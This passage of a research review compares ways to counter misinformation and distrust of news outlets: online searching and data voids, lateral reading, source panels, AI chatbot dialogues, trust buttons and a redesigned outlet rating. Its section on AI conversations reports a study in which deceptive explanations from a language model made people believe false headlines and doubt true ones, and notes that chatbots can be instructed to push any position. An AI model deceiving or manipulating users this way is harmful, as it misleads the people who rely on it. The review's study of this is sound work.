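That advantage comes partly from the task. A reader can find a logical flaw in the statement itself, but she can't tell whether an outlet is reliable by looking at one of its articles. To answer a question such as "Does this site correct its mistakes?", she needs facts she doesn't have, so she will probably rely on her existing opinion. If the interface includes the facts in the question ("This site left four false stories uncorrected. Is that a good sign?"), she has to trust whoever collected them. If she is already suspicious, she is likely to notice that the question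 implies a verdict, and she may feel that someone is steering her.

One remedy is to let readers check the facts on the spot. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people saw a claim and an AI system's verdict, with a stated level of certainty, and could click on boxes to read the evidence. After each decision, the researchers asked whether participants had relied on the verdict, the certainty, the explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. This design gives readers a verdict and the means to test it, so it falls between displays that only give a verdict and displays that leave the judgment to readers.

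### What happens when people search for themselves

Schools, platforms and government agencies often advise people to look up a doubtful story online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with American participants. The articles were popular, most were only two or three days old, and six professional fact-checkers judged which were true. Some participants were encouraged to search online before judging an article. The table shows how much searching changed the percentage of articles that people rated as true.

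| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with a separate group | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, with the same articles 3–6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Searchers compared with a separate group, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

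Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments, by roughly a fifth in the first four. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

People who tried to find out whether a story was false ended up believing it more than people who hadn't tried. This is the outcome opponents of corrections feared, though it isn't strictly a backfire effect, because an invitation to check a story isn't quite a correction or a warning. The evidence for it is far better than the evidence for any backfire from a verdict.

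However, experiments 2 to 4, which questioned the same people twice, had no group that judged an article twice without searching. People tend to believe a claim more when they see it again, so repetition could explain some of the rise in belief. Experiments 1 and 5 avoid this problem because they compared randomly assigned groups, and in both, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones. Searching seems to make people more likely to believe articles in general, and its effect on discernment is unclear.

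The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information. Few reputable outlets cover an invented story, and fact-checkers take days or weeks to reach it, if they ever do. Meanwhile, low-quality sites copy it from one another, so someone who searches for the story finds several sites that seem to confirm it.

The fifth experiment recorded what participants saw on Google. Of the people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to a site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding links to the original article reduced these figures to 57% and 18%.

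One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Searches that included "engineered famine" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it mostly turns up outlets that do. Publishers of such stories sometimes encourage readers to search for distinctive phrases like this one.

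Only about 9% of searches used the exact headline or web address, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. Based on the published figures, these searches made up roughly a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site, so telling people not to paste headlines would solve only part of the problem.

A data void can mislead a reader even without motivated reasoning. In an invented example, a reader gives a story a 0.30 chance of being true and then finds it on three other sites. If each site checked the story independently and was twice as likely to run a true story as a false one, her belief should rise to 0.77. If all three copied the article she had read, it should stay at 0.30. A page of search results doesn't show whether the sites checked the story or copied it. Searchers whose politics matched an article's were slightly more likely to see unreliable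 sites, but the difference could be due to chance.

Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included many unreliable sites, but among those who saw only highly rated sites, belief was the same as in the group that didn't search. This comparison isn't randomized, because people's search terms helped determine their results. If it is right, though, even good results failed to reduce belief in false stories, probably because reputable sites seldom mention them.

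The results for true articles may matter more for labels on outlets. Searching increased belief in true articles from low-quality outlets by between 8 and 12 points in the first three experiments. For true articles from mainstream outlets, the effect ranged from a rise of 4.5 points to a fall of 2.4 that could be due to chance. Looking up an outlet's stories therefore tends to help the outlets that a rater would mark down. This is reasonable when the stories are true, but a reader who checks her favourite site's articles this way will probably be reassured whether or not they are true.

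### Checking the outlet instead of the story

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about its publisher. Professional fact-checkers do this when they land on an unfamiliar site, while most readers stay on the page and judge it by its appearance. In a field study by Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022), lessons in lateral reading made high-school students better at judging the credibility of online material.

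Aslett and colleagues' participants were checking an article, so their results don't apply directly to someone who looks up a publisher. A search for a well-known outlet such as Daily Kos or Fox News is less likely to hit a data void, because many people have written about it. But the search results include both critics and defenders, and a loyal reader has some reason, from her point of view, to believe the defenders. Lateral reading also starts from doubt about a site, and a reader who has opened the same site every morning for ten years probably has none.

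An information panel puts facts about the publisher, such as who owns it or when it began, next to its content so that readers don't have to look them up. YouTube, for example, places a notice under videos from broadcasters that receive government money and leaves viewers to decide what that means. The grey state-media tags that Betzer and colleagues tested worked the same way. Most participants overlooked them, and a few seemed to take them as a recommendation. If a panel doesn't explain why its facts matter, readers can take it as either a warning or a recommendation.

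The simplest panel shows only the publisher's name. In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021) showed 7,274 people recent articles with or without their source. Seeing the source made people more likely to believe articles from mainstream outlets and less likely to believe those from low-quality ones. People also judged articles more accurately when they could read the full text rather than just the headline and opening lines.

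These participants judged popular articles that the researchers picked that day, and few can have read the low-quality sites regularly. An unfamiliar name or amateurish design puts off people who are new to a site, but its name would reassure regular readers. Hiding the name while they judge the site's articles might work better for them. Clayton and colleagues' experiment with CNN and Fox News logos suggests that hiding the name would make little difference for a story with no political slant.

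### Conversations with an AI system

A chatbot can respond to the reader's own reasons, which neither a label nor a panel can do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average compared with that of people who discussed something else, and the effect was still there two months later.

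Many psychologists had thought that evidence could not change such believers' minds because the beliefs met emotional needs. The result suggests that many of them had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. This offers some hope of persuading loyal readers of an unreliable site, whose reasons for trusting it also differ from person to person.

However, the chatbot does take a side. It gives a verdict with reasons after the reader has explained her view. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can also use this method to promote whatever position they choose. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, covering political issues and positions from both parties. The models changed people's views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive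 and xAI's Grok the least.

A model can also generate arguments for false claims. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged headlines with an AI system's help. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong labels without explanations did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Adding reasons to a verdict therefore makes it more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, and a reader who enjoyed the conversation may not be able to tell whether the verdict was right.

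None of these experiments measured trust in a news outlet. A conversation about an outlet would also be harder to get right than one about a conspiracy theory, because specific facts can contradict a conspiracy theory, but reliability is a rate across hundreds of stories. If a reader says her site was right about one scandal and a chatbot replies with one false story, both points are fair and carry the same weight. To go further, the chatbot would need a representative sample of the site's stories. It would also need the reader's trust, and in Hoq and colleagues' experiment, conservatives followed ChatGPT's verdicts less closely than liberals did.

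### Trust buttons

In 2023 Globig and colleagues proposed adding a "Trust" button beside the "Like" button on social media, so that readers could reward one another for accuracy. Likes reward interesting posts, and people learn to share more of whatever earns likes, including false stories.

In a 2026 study, behavioural scientists tested the trust button in simulated Facebook feeds. Participants gave trusts to accurate posts more often than to inaccurate ones. Even when a post clashed with their politics, they were three times more likely to trust it if it was accurate. People who received trusts for their own posts learned to share more accurate material and less misinformation, and those who received feedback on 80 posts learned more than those who received it on 16.

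In these simulations, participants earned trusts when they shared accurate information. On a real platform, the feedback comes from friends and followers, and a Daily Kos reader's followers would presumably click "Trust" on Daily Kos stories. Those clicks would lead her to believe the site is reliable. The button could work better if the platform also showed how people outside her circle had voted, much as Community Notes requires support from both sides. No major platform has adopted the button.

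*The Misleading count* describes the reverse idea, a number beside a post showing how many people have marked it as misleading. In an American experiment, the count lowered willingness to share misinformation by 0.36 points among Democrats and 0.24 among Republicans, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In Britain, a high count lowered it by 0.42 points among Labour voters and 0.14 among Conservatives. Like a trust button, the count shows a verdict reached by other readers.

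### Redesigning a red mark

Suppose that a reader's favourite site, the invented *Harbour Post*, carries a red mark that says "Unreliable". A designer who wanted to ask a question instead could replace it with this sequence:

1. The display asks, "Of this site's last 100 stories about official reports, how many got the main findings right?" She answers 80.
2. She picks any ten of the 100 stories.
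3. For each one, the display shows the headline beside the relevant passage of the report, with a link to the full document, and asks, "Does the report support this headline?"
4. It shows her own count next to her first answer. The rater's full assessment is one click away.

Letting a sceptical reader pick the stories matters because she will otherwise suspect that the rater picked the worst ones. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.20 chance that the outlet is poor and gets 50% of its stories right, and a 0.80 chance that it is good and gets 90% right. She checks ten stories and finds five wrong. If she picked them without knowing which were wrong, her belief that the outlet is poor should rise to 0.98. Now suppose the rater picked them. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the rater is honest, and that a hostile rater could always find five errors to show her. Her belief should then rise only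 to 0.22, about as much as it would after a red mark.

The calculation assumes that she checks all ten stories and judges each headline fairly. She may pick stories that she remembers as good, or excuse errors that suit her politics. Most readers won't check ten stories, given how few of Gallup/Knight's participants clicked even one button to see the reasons for a rating. A practical version might let her check a single story and combine her result with those of other readers, although she would then have to trust them.

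Researchers have tested several of these elements, but separately and never on a site that participants read every day.

| Element | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | In the *Boston Herald* experiments, people rated the paper less accurate after seeing what it had left out, even when the omission suited their side | Few of them read the paper, and nobody saw a verdict instead |
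| The reader's own estimate first | Duncan's participants lowered their ratings after seeing a poor assessment | No group saw the assessment without giving a rating first |
| A question instead of an explanation | Danry and colleagues found that questions beat correct explanations | They tested logic, with no facts about an outlet |
| Documents supplied by the display | Aslett and colleagues found that open searching raises belief in false articles | Supplying the documents should avoid data voids, but nobody in these experiments compared the two |
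| Stories that the reader picks | None | Whether she would pick fairly, or bother to pick |

The first element has the strongest evidence, but that evidence is also a reason for caution. Learning of left-wing bias made Biden voters think the *Herald* newsletter was much less accurate but hardly reduced their sign-ups. The *Harbour Post* reader might complete the exercise, agree that half of the headlines were wrong, and still open the site the next morning.

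No published experiment appears to have compared giving readers a verdict on a news outlet they favor with asking them to evaluate it themselves. The Kenyan and Nigerian experiment compared the two approaches on posts about COVID-19, and Danry and colleagues compared them on short arguments. *Combating misinformation* reports a much larger comparison, in which 33,233 Americans saw true, false and misleading headlines in an identical setting after one of nine interventions. Many kinds of intervention improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in sharing. But participants judged individual headlines on health and politics, so the results can't show how they would have reacted to criticism of an outlet they trusted.
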